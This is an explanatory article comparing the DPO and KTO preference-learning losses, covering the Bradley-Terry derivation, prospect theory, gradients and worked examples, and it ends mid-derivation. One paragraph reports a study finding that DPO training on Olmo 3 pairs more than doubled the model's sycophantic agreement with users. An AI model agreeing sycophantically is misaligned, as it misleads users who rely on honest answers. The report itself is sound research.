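# DPO and KTO: deriving a preference-learning loss from a choice model or designing it from prospect theory

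## What are DPO and KTO, and what separates a derived loss from a heuristic one?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) are two methods for adjusting a language model to judgements of its answers. Each lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits a stored set of those judgements. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives its loss from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of how people choose between two options. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) bases the design of its loss on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people decide about risky gains and losses of money. The two losses share most of their components and can train on the same data, but the reasons for their particular forms differ.

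### Policies and judgements

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of these probabilities for the tokens in y. Researchers call this distribution over responses a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a policy that imitates whatever the text contains, which is not always what a user wants. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

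Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first correction. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable, which is still imitation. Getting people to say which of two responses is better is often easier than having an expert write one, so a second stage of training typically uses judgements instead of demonstrations.

Before DPO, the leading way to train a language model on human preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts a score for any response. They then had the language model generate new responses and reinforced the ones that scored well, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This procedure is slow and often unstable. DPO and KTO don't use a separate reward model and, in their basic form, don't require generating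 new responses during training.

DPO needs preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which was preferred. The Anthropic dialogue data on which Rafailov and colleagues trained contain 170,000 conversations, each ending in such a pair. KTO needs only binary feedback, which labels a single response as desirable or undesirable without comparing it to another, as when a user clicks a thumbs-up button. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation of the KTO code in a widely used training library, gives a minimal example with the prompt "The sky is", the completion "blue", and the label "true".

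Preference pairs are easy to convert into binary feedback. The Hugging Face code does this automatically by marking the preferred response desirable and the other undesirable. This mislabels one of the responses when both are good or both are bad. For example, the better of two poor answers counts as desirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the assumption behind this labeling naive but adopt it in their experiments for simplicity.

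### The implied reward and the reference policy

Both methods keep a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one that SFT produced. This is the reference policy, π_ref. Both score a response by its implied reward, the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under the reference policy:

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

DPO multiplies this quantity by a positive constant β. The logarithm is about 0.69 if training has doubled the probability of a response, about −0.69 if training has halved it, and zero for every response before training starts. "Reward" is a slightly misleading name, because the number measures how far training has moved a response's probability and reflects quality only to the extent that training has moved the right responses.

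The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies is the average of the same logarithm over responses sampled from the current policy. It is zero when the policies agree exactly and positive otherwise, so it measures how far the current policy has drifted overall. The objective from which DPO starts includes the KL divergence as a penalty, weighted by β. KTO uses it as a baseline for scoring individual responses.

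Both losses also use the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at zero and flattens out at both ends. The Bradley-Terry model uses it to convert the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a person prefers the first. KTO uses it to represent how good or bad a response feels relative to the baseline. Researchers can compare the Bradley-Terry probability with how often people actually prefer the first response, but they can't directly observe the felt value in KTO.

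### What one training step does

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a forum post, and a rater prefers summary A to summary B. In a DPO step, the training program computes a score for each summary (its scaled implied reward), subtracts B's score from A's, and changes the model's parameters to widen the gap. Each step is weighted according to the current gap. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when the scores are equal, about 0.02 when A leads by 4, and about 0.98 when B leads by 4. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without this weighting and found that it could make the model's text degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, a step can widen the gap while making both summaries less probable, as long as B's probability falls faster.

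A KTO step uses one summary and its label. The program computes the summary's implied reward and compares it with the baseline, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference overall. It then pushes the reward above the baseline if the summary is labeled desirable, or below it if undesirable. Raising the rewards of all responses brings little benefit, because the baseline rises with them.

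KTO's push is strongest for responses near the baseline and fades in both directions. At a scaled distance of 4, on either side, it has about one fourteenth of its maximum strength. When the model scores an example far in the wrong direction, DPO's push is therefore close to its maximum, while KTO's is close to zero. KTO's behaviour helps if the example is mislabelled and hurts if the label is correct but the example is difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

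### How researchers compare the results

The common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a fixed comparison response. Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead, called an LLM judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, Rafailov and colleagues measured a win rate of about 61 per cent for DPO against human-written summaries of Reddit posts, and 57 per cent for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

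They then compared GPT-4's judgments with people's on a direct comparison between DPO's and PPO's summaries. People preferred DPO's 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54 per cent of the time when also asked which summary was more concise, but only 47 per cent of the time when asked simply which was better, because it then favoured longer and more repetitive text than people did. Adding the question about conciseness therefore changed which method won. With that question included, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on 67 per cent of individual comparisons, while two human raters agreed with each other on 65 per cent. This is decent support for using GPT-4 in place of human raters, though it also shows how often human raters disagree.

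### Where the two methods are in use

DPO is a regular part of published training recipes. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which texts a model was trained on, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical ingredients of post-training. The Allen Institute for AI used them in that order for its Olmo 3 reasoning models. The reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, which means an automatic check, for instance of a mathematical answer, replaces a learned score. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), it brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT.

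Mistral used DPO as the final training stage for its Ministral 3 reasoning models, after reinforcement learning, to improve their conversation. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an online variant in which the current policy generates two candidate responses. A reward model, which the original DPO had made unnecessary, labels each response with the probability that it is the better one. The loss then weights the responses by these probabilities instead of treating one as the outright winner.

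DPO does not always work without adjustments. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that running DPO on Olmo 3's preference data produced a model less accurate on benchmarks than the SFT model it started from. DPO became useful after changes that included turning off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the model's specialised sub-networks.

Much of the data behind these recipes contains no human choice. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down Olmo 3's preference pairs. In 125,000 of them, the "preferred" response is simply the one from a 32-billion-parameter model, and the "rejected" response is the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A GPT model judged another 125,000, and 10,000 more cover multi-turn conversations. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically with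 users more than twice as often as before, and the pairs built from a strong and a weak model contributed more to this increase than the GPT-judged pairs.

KTO has a smaller following than DPO. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the March announcement of a major release of the company's training library, lists DPO in the library's stable core and KTO as a candidate for promotion to it. It also compares nine libraries, of which five offered DPO and two offered KTO, one of them through TRL. Hugging Face's *TRL*, the package page for a later release, lists both methods among the library's main trainers.

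Olmo 3, Ministral 3 and Instella-MoE all use DPO for preference learning. Published uses of KTO are mostly research projects, often with unpaired data. *CCISolver* (2025), which repairs code comments that no longer match the code, uses KTO because its data are unpaired. *MR-Align* (2025) applies KTO to the factual accuracy of reasoning models, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to diffusion language models. Laboratories that keep their training recipes private may also use KTO.

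### Derivation, guarantee, heuristic

A loss has a **derivation** when it is the negative log-likelihood of the data under a stated model of choice. The model has to give a probability for every judgement a rater could make, and minimising the loss finds the parameters that make the collected judgements most probable. The features of the loss then follow from the model. For example, the weights in the DPO step above follow from the logarithm of the logistic function, so a critic who dislikes them has to dispute an assumption behind the derivation.

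A **guarantee** is a theorem about what minimising the loss yields, and under what conditions. It can hold even when the assumptions used to derive the loss are false. For example, statisticians can derive squared error by assuming that measurement errors follow a normal distribution. Even if the errors don't, a sufficiently flexible model that minimises squared error on enough data will recover the average outcome for each input, as long as the variance is finite. A sound derivation can also come with a guarantee whose conditions no real dataset meets. Rafailov and colleagues claim that DPO is consistent, meaning that it converges to the correct answer as data accumulate, but only under suitable assumptions about how the preferences arose.

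A **heuristic** loss has a shape that someone borrowed by analogy or kept because it performed well. Much good engineering is heuristic, and experiments can support it strongly. But the shape doesn't follow from an assumption, so it is harder to predict how the loss will behave on new kinds of data.

It is harder to say whether KTO's loss is derived or heuristic. Ethayarajh and colleagues present it under the heading "Derivation", where they replace Kahneman and Tversky's value curve with the logistic function because the original is numerically unstable, replace its loss-aversion coefficient with two adjustable weights, and assume that people judge a response against everything the model might have written. These are design decisions, and no step computes the probability of a label. The heading is still defensible, because they want to maximise the value people get from a response instead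 of the likelihood of their stated preferences, and economists who maximise expected utility reason in much the same way. That argument depends on having the right utility, and Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the curve for gambles is "almost certainly different" from the one for text.

Later papers tend to overlook this distinction. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) classify methods by the likelihood model underlying each objective, and list Bradley-Terry for DPO and prospect theory for KTO. But the part of prospect theory that KTO borrows only assigns a subjective value to an outcome. Getting a likelihood from it would require another rule that relates this value to the probability that a rater clicks thumbs-up. *SLIME* (2026) describes KTO as "grounded in prospect theory", which could mean anything from a derivation to a loose resemblance.

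DPO's derivation holds only for data that its choice model describes. That model, Bradley-Terry, represents a rater who might have chosen either response. Some of the Olmo 3 data pair a strong model's response with a weak one's, and the larger model's response is always labeled as preferred. Bradley-Terry can't fit these labels exactly, because no finite difference in scores gives a probability of one. The DPO loss is evidently still useful on such pairs, but the support for using it there comes from benchmark results, much as it would for a heuristic loss.

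## How is DPO's loss derived from the Bradley-Terry model?

The derivation combines the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for how people choose between two things, with the objective RLHF already used, then eliminates the reward so that only the policy remains. Most of the steps are algebra. The derivation makes assumptions about people at the start, where it adopts the choice model, and at the end, where the loss treats raters' choices as independent.

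### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, independently of the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who had used the same formula for chess tournaments in the 1920s. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest in the subject to sensory testing, where people judge tastes and smells more easily, and tire less, if they compare only a few samples at a time. The model gives each item i a positive number w_i, its worth, and asserts that a person choosing between i and j picks i with probability

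P(i over j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

If each worth is written as the exponential of a score, w_i = exp(s_i), the same formula becomes the logistic function of a difference:

P(i over j) = σ(s_i − s_j)

Items with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent.

The Bradley-Terry model is restrictive. Four items make six pairs, and without a model each pair could have its own unrelated probability. The model has only three free parameters, because multiplying all four worths by a constant leaves the probabilities unchanged. Bradley illustrates this with a taste test of four variants of a product. Tasters made 372 comparisons, but nobody compared variant 3 with variant 4. The fitted worths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so the model predicts that a taster would pick variant 3 over variant 4 about 62 per cent of the time.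 It can predict this because it requires odds to multiply. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1.

Bradley and Terry proposed the choice model behind DPO in 1952. Bradley describes it as a "heuristic extension" of the ordinary binomial model for two items, so they reached it by something like a convenient guess. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen later justifications, several of which involve no psychology. For example, of all the sets of probabilities that would reproduce the total number of wins each item received, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the highest entropy, which roughly means that they add the fewest further assumptions.

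The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the model a basis in behaviour in 1959. His choice axiom covers choices from sets of any size. If P_T(i) is the probability that a person chooses i from the full set T, then the probability of choosing i from a smaller set S must be

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / Σ P_T(k), summing over every k in S

Under Luce's choice axiom, removing some options leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Suppose diners choose among three dishes 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, and the least popular one runs out. Under the axiom, the other two then split the orders 62.5 to 37.5. Setting each item's worth proportional to P_T(i) and letting S contain two items gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Hamilton and colleagues report that Luce defended the axiom for simple decisions but accepted that a complex choice, made in stages, probably depends on how the person groups the options.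 Comparing two long answers may well be complex in this sense, although DPO needs only the axiom's consequence for pairs.

The random-utility account explains why the same person might choose differently on another occasion, which neither formula does. It assumes that people always choose the option that seems better at that moment, but that their impressions fluctuate. The impression of item i is its score plus random noise, s_i + ε_i. Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927 with normally distributed noise. If the noise is instead independent for each item and follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two noise terms has a logistic distribution. The probability that i seems better than j is then exactly σ(s_i − s_j).

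In 1967, Thompson and Singh suggested that a sensation results from a large number of small stimuli, which might explain where Gumbel noise comes from. If people respond to the average of these stimuli, the noise is approximately normal. If they respond to the strongest one, it is approximately Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus. Pairwise choices can't confirm this explanation, because other noise distributions produce the same pairwise probabilities. Thurstone's model is also hard to distinguish from Bradley and Terry's, because the two give very similar results when fitted to data.

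On any of these readings, the scores measure how reliably people choose one item over another, which may differ from how strongly they prefer it. Almost every rater would prefer an answer to a copy with one misspelt word, so the model must give the two very different scores, even if the mistake is trivial.

The scores also depend on who made the choices. In another of Bradley's examples, two judges compared roast pork from hogs raised on three diets. One judge's choices gave the diets worths of 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47, and the other's gave 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17. Pooling the data gives 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, which matches neither judge's worths. DPO fits such pooled scores because its reward depends on the prompt and the response but not on the rater.

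### From a reward to a loss on the policy

Rafailov and colleagues apply the model to responses. They assume that every response y to a prompt x has a true reward r*(x, y), which nobody observes, and that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

p*(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂))

This is the main assumption about people. Whether human comparisons satisfy it is an empirical question, which the algebra below doesn't help answer.

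The next ingredient is the objective that RLHF maximises for a given reward r:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π

The KL penalty is a design choice that keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

For a single prompt, the best policy has an exact formula. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

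where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms shows that the objective equals

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy π appears only in the second term, which is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise (Gibbs' inequality), so π* maximizes the objective. This conclusion is a theorem, and it holds for any reward with a finite Z(x), provided that π can be any probability distribution. A neural network with a fixed number of parameters can't represent every distribution, so a real model may only approximate π*.

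Other researchers knew this formula before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because of Z(x). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and Z(x) has a term for each of them. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

This identity is the same equation, rearranged to express a response's reward as its implied reward under the optimal policy plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

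The choice model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain β log Z(x), so subtracting one from the other removes it:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log [π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]

This equation is also an identity. Applying it to the true reward r* turns the Bradley-Terry assumption about people's preferences into a statement about the optimal policy. The probability that people prefer y₁ is the logistic function of the right-hand side, and a language model can compute every quantity there.

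Z(x) cancels in any choice model that depends only on the difference between the two rewards, whether or not it uses the logistic function. Thurstone's model is one example, and the same steps would lead to a slightly different loss. They would fail for a model that used the absolute level of the rewards, such as one in which people choose more carefully when both answers are good.

It remains to estimate the optimal policy from data. Rafailov and colleagues replace π* with the policy in training, π_θ, where θ stands for the model's parameters, and fit it by maximum likelihood, a standard **statistical principle**. This carries a further **assumption about people**, that each choice is independent of the others once the prompts and responses are given, so that the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the negative logarithm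 turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the data gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ]

Here y_w is the response the rater preferred and y_l is the one the rater rejected. RLHF trains its separate reward model with the same loss, but with the reward model's outputs in place of DPO's scaled log-ratios. This explains the DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

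A similar derivation works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Each choice follows Luce's formula, with exp(r) as a response's worth, so Z(x) cancels from the numerator and denominator each time. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *DPO Unchained* that the choice model can also be replaced. They separate it from the log-likelihood and substitute a much more general model that lets people decline to choose.

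### Rewards that no choice can tell apart

Subtracting the rewards removes Z(x), but it also removes anything else that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

for some function f of the prompt alone. Adding f(x) raises or lowers the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount.

Equivalent rewards give the same choice probabilities because f(x) cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. Preference data therefore can't identify f, but the optimal policy doesn't depend on it. In the formula for π*, adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels.

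This matters because DPO allows only reward functions of the form β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function is equivalent to one of this form, as long as β is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability. Given any reward r, the equivalent reward r − β log Z(x) has this form, with π equal to the optimal policy for r.

"Direct Preference Optimization" also proves that each class of equivalent rewards contains only one reward of this form. If there were two, they would differ by some f(x), and the policy in one would equal the policy in the other multiplied by exp(f(x)/β). Each policy's probabilities must sum to one, so the multiplier must be one and f(x) must be zero.

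Preference data alone therefore doesn't make implied rewards comparable across prompts. A response with an implied reward of 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one with an implied reward of 1 on another, because raters never compared the two.

Unlike the zero point, the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt has a definite meaning, because it equals the log-odds of preferring one response to the other. Doubling every reward would therefore change the preference probabilities, for example from 73 per cent to 88 per cent.

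### An example with three responses

Suppose β is 1 and a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the least probable response has the highest reward.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
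| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The products in the fourth column add up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each of them by Z gives the optimal probabilities. The optimal policy produces C a little over half the time and A 18 per cent of the time, because dropping A would increase the KL penalty by more than it would increase the expected reward. This policy's objective is 1.027, which equals log Z, as expected from the theorem. The objective is 0.7 for the reference policy and 0.39 for a policy that always answers C.

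Each log-ratio in the last column is 1.027 less than the corresponding reward. C's log-ratio minus A's is therefore 0.973 − (−1.027) = 2, the same as the difference in their rewards. The logistic function of 2 is 0.881, so under the Bradley-Terry model people prefer C to A about 88 per cent of the time. Adding 5 to all three rewards would multiply Z by about 148 but leave the last two columns unchanged.

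DPO works through the table from right to left. Its training data contain no rewards, only a record of choices in which C beats A in about 881 of every 1,000 comparisons. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the predicted probability that C beats A is 0.5 and the average loss on these comparisons is log 2, or 0.693. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.365 when C's log-ratio exceeds A's by 2. These comparisons determine only that difference, but comparisons between B and either A or C determine a second one. Because the three probabilities must add up to one, the two differences determine the whole policy.

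In the derivation, β comes entirely from the RLHF objective, not from people's choices. The loss therefore reflects both the raters' preferences and the developer's decision about how far to move the policy. With the same rewards and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would produce C more than 99.99 per cent of the time, although people's preferences would be unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 5 in an experiment on generating positive film reviews.

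### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the model. Let u be the scaled implied reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The loss on one pair is −log σ(u), and its derivative with respect to u is −σ(−u). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters is

∇L_DPO = −β E[ σ(−u) · (∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)) ]

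Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient, which widens the gap between the two responses. The reference policy is fixed, so it contributes nothing to the difference in brackets and affects a step only through u. (An appendix to the DPO paper swaps the two responses partway through this calculation, which reverses the weight. The version in the main text is correct.)

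The weight σ(−u) is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model, with the current scores, gives to the choice the rater didn't make. This is why a pair counts for less once the model ranks it correctly. How fast the weight shrinks depends on β. If training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by a factor R, the weight is

σ(−u) = 1 / (1 + R^β)

Suppose the odds have grown a hundredfold. With β = 1, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.01, so the pair has almost no further influence. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.39.

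"Correctly" here refers to the implied rewards, which measure change from the reference policy. If the reference made the rejected response a thousand times as probable as the preferred one, increasing the preferred response's relative probability a hundredfold still leaves the rejected response ten times as probable, yet at β = 1 the pair's weight is only about 0.01. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that even the optimal policy can favour the response that people like less. In the example above, this would happen to A and C if the reward of C were 0.5 instead of 2. People would prefer C 62 per cent of the time, but the optimal policy would still produce A more often. In Yang and colleagues' view, DPO's derivation has a hidden assumption that such cases don't occur. However, the algebra doesn't need this assumption, because the reward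 difference equals the difference in scaled log-ratios whichever response the optimal policy favours.

The weight never reaches zero, so even a correctly ranked pair keeps affecting the model. If many raters judge the same pair and some disagree, their labels push the gap between the two scores in opposite directions until the pushes balance. In the example, this happens when the scores of C and A differ by 2. The 88.1 per cent of labels that favour C then each have a weight of 0.119, and the 11.9 per cent that favour A each have a weight of 0.881, so the total pushes are equal. A pair with only one label has no opposing push, so its gradient always pushes the gap wider. Only updates from other pairs, which change the same parameters, or the end of training can stop the gap from growing.

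## How is KTO's loss built from prospect theory?

Ethayarajh and colleagues built KTO by replacing each part of prospect theory with something a training program can compute. Some replacements keep the property that mattered in the original, and others lose it. It is easier to tell which after seeing how the theory applies to money.

### Prospect theory for money

Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account, a person judges a gamble by the average utility of the wealth it could leave them with. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) argued that this describes people's decisions poorly and proposed prospect theory as an alternative. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) extended the theory to gambles with any number of outcomes. KTO draws on this later version, called cumulative prospect theory.

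In prospect theory, people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point and pay little attention to their final wealth. In the experiments, the reference point was simply having neither won nor lost anything. A value function turns the distance into felt value. For an outcome z and a reference point z₀, it is

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z ≥ z₀

v(z) = −λ (z₀ − z)^α if z < z₀

An exponent α below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, so a second $100 adds less value than the first. A coefficient λ above 1 produces loss aversion, so a loss counts λ times as much as a gain of the same size.

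Tversky and Kahneman estimated the curve from the choices of 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts on a computer. The median estimates were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. Loss aversion is also visible in the raw answers, where the median student wanted a possible win of at least $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. Tversky and Kahneman trusted the general shape of the curve more than the exact numbers, since fitting so many parameters to each person is problematic.

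The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. The median student valued a 5 per cent chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payoff, but a 95 per cent chance at only $78. Tversky and Kahneman described this pattern with the function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, the function raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones. For a gamble with several possible gains, the function applies to the probability of winning at least a given amount. An outcome's weight is the function's value for winning at least that amount minus its value for winning more. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, give the example of a 60 per cent chance of $50 and a 20 per cent chance of $100. Suppose a person perceives the 80 per cent chance of winning at least $50 correctly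 but perceives the 20 per cent chance of $100 as 30 per cent. The $100 then has a weight of 0.3 and the $50 has a weight of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the extreme outcome is overweighted and the moderate one underweighted.

Another gamble from Liu and colleagues offers an 80 per cent chance of winning $100 and a 20 per cent chance of losing $100. On average it pays $60. For a person with the median parameters, the calculation goes as follows:

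- Winning has a value of 100^0.88 = 57.5, and losing has a value of −2.25 × 57.5 = −129.5.
- The decision weights are 0.607 for winning and 0.257 for losing. They don't add up to one, which the theory allows when a gamble mixes gains and losses.
- The gamble's total value is 0.607 × 57.5 − 0.257 × 129.5, or about 1.7.
- A sure gain with a value of 1.7 is about $1.80.

This person would give up a gamble worth $60 on average for less than two dollars. The exact figure is sensitive to small changes in the parameters because it comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers. A λ of 2, for example, would raise it to about $7. Much of the drop from $60 comes from the decision weights, since the same value function gives about $30 with the true probabilities.

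### From dollars to nats

In KTO, the outcome is the implied reward of a response, without DPO's factor β. It is measured in nats, the units of information based on natural logarithms.

Ethayarajh and colleagues give two reasons for using the implied reward. First, language models learn by reducing the surprisal of text, −log π(y|x), and the implied reward is the amount by which a response's surprisal has fallen since training started. Second, the identity that DPO uses relates the implied reward to the true reward in the RLHF objective.

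A log-ratio can be positive or negative, like a sum of money, so it can be treated as a gain or a loss. But the students in the 1992 experiment saw the dollar amounts on a screen, whereas a rater sees only the text of a response and doesn't know its probability under either model. The log-ratio also changes during training, even though the text stays the same.

The rater's opinion enters KTO only through the label, which determines the direction in which training should move the outcome. The value therefore measures how far the policy's changes agree with the label. Diminishing sensitivity here means that each further increase in agreement adds less value. This is a reasonable property for a loss, but it is different from prospect theory's claim about money.

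### From a power curve to a logistic one

The exponent in the original value function makes optimisation numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the power curve with the logistic function, σ(β(z − z₀)). One likely source of the instability is the slope of z^0.88, which is 0.88/z^0.12 and grows without limit as z approaches zero, the value every response has when training starts.

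Like the power curve, the logistic function is concave for gains and convex for losses, so it preserves diminishing sensitivity on both sides. Tversky and Kahneman cared most about the qualitative shape, so this is a fairly mild substitution, though it does have consequences.

The logistic function is bounded above. With β = 0.1, a gain of 10 nats raises the value 0.23 above its midpoint, and no gain can raise it by more than 0.5. On the power curve, which has no upper limit, a gain a hundred times larger is worth about 58 times as much.

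The logistic function also has a built-in scale, which a power curve lacks. Multiplying all the sums in a gamble by the same number multiplied the students' cash equivalents by roughly that number, and Tversky and Kahneman point out that only a power curve makes this scaling exact in their theory. A logistic curve looks nearly straight over small distances and nearly flat over large ones, so KTO needs a parameter, β, to set the distance at which it bends. A larger β makes the curve flatten sooner, which Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret as more risk aversion for gains and more risk seeking for losses. They set β to 0.1 by default. In practice it limits how far the policy moves from the reference, much like DPO's β, although KTO introduces it to control curvature.

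The logistic function is equally steep at equal distances above and below the reference point, so loss aversion has to come from another part of KTO's loss.

### No decision weights

KTO leaves out prospect theory's weighting function, which describes how people distort probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this distortion isn't relevant because people don't see a language model's full probability distribution. Raters indeed don't see how probable each response is, but Tversky and Kahneman meant their theory to cover events of unknown probability as well, such as the movement of a stock index. The absence of stated probabilities therefore doesn't by itself make the weights irrelevant.

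KTO averages over the stored training examples. Apart from the weights for the two labels, each example counts according to how often it occurs in the data. Prospect theory instead averages over the outcomes the gamble could produce. For a language model, the corresponding average would be over the responses it could generate, which may differ a good deal from the stored ones.

A year later, Liu and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on KTO, noted that KTO ignores the weighting function and in effect treats people's perception of probability as accurate. They added the distortion in people's perception to DPO, KTO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by limiting how much the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any one token can influence the loss. They also updated the reference policy during training. The resulting variants, trained on stored data, performed as well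 as versions of the same methods that generate fresh responses during training, although most of the improvement came from updating the reference policy.

The new weights depend on another analogy, in which Liu and colleagues assume that people's distortion of probabilities has the same shape for texts as it does for money. They make this assumption because measuring how people perceive probabilities over a huge space of possible texts is intractable, and they list it as a limitation.

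### Loss aversion attached to the label

KTO replaces prospect theory's single coefficient λ with two weights, λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones. Prospect theory applies λ to any outcome below the reference point, whereas KTO sets the weight by the response's label, regardless of which side of the reference point the response is currently on. For example, a desirable response that the policy has made much less probable is a loss when measured in nats, but it still gets λ_D.

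Ethayarajh and colleagues defend this by arguing that, if training succeeds, all desirable responses will end up above the reference point and all undesirable ones below it, so weighting by label will be the same as weighting by sign. They acknowledge that the two differ during training, and suggest that a future version could give a desirable response more weight while it lies below the reference point.

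By default, λ_D and λ_U both equal 1, and the logistic curve is symmetric, so KTO has no loss aversion. Yet loss aversion is the best-known finding of prospect theory and the first one Ethayarajh and colleagues mention in their abstract. Matching the median student's loss aversion with equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples would require λ_U to be 2.25 times λ_D.

Their advice for unbalanced data goes the other way. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, they generally recommend weights that satisfy

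1 ≤ (λ_D n_D) / (λ_U n_U) ≤ 4/3

If there are ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, λ_U stays at 1 and λ_D lies between 10 and about 13.3, so desirable responses have at least as much total weight as undesirable ones. This range came from experiments in which a ratio of desirable to undesirable weight of 4/3 worked best on a mixture of three datasets, and a ratio of 1 worked best on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-generated judgements. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest favouring the undesirable side for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more. A developer could decide which mistakes are worse without any theory of how raters feel about losses.

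### The reference point

Prospect theory offers little guidance on where the reference point should be. Tversky and Kahneman write that it is set during framing, an earlier phase of decision-making, and that no formal theory of framing exists. In a simple gamble, the natural reference point is zero dollars, but a response to a prompt has no obvious neutral level.

Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a response in relation to everything the model might have written. The reference point is then the average implied reward over responses sampled from the current policy, which is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy:

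z₀ = KL(π_θ(y′|x) ‖ π_ref(y′|x))

This choice has an attractive property. At the policy that maximises the RLHF objective, the implied reward is r(x, y)/β − log Z(x), and the KL divergence is the average of the same expression. Subtracting one from the other cancels log Z(x) and leaves

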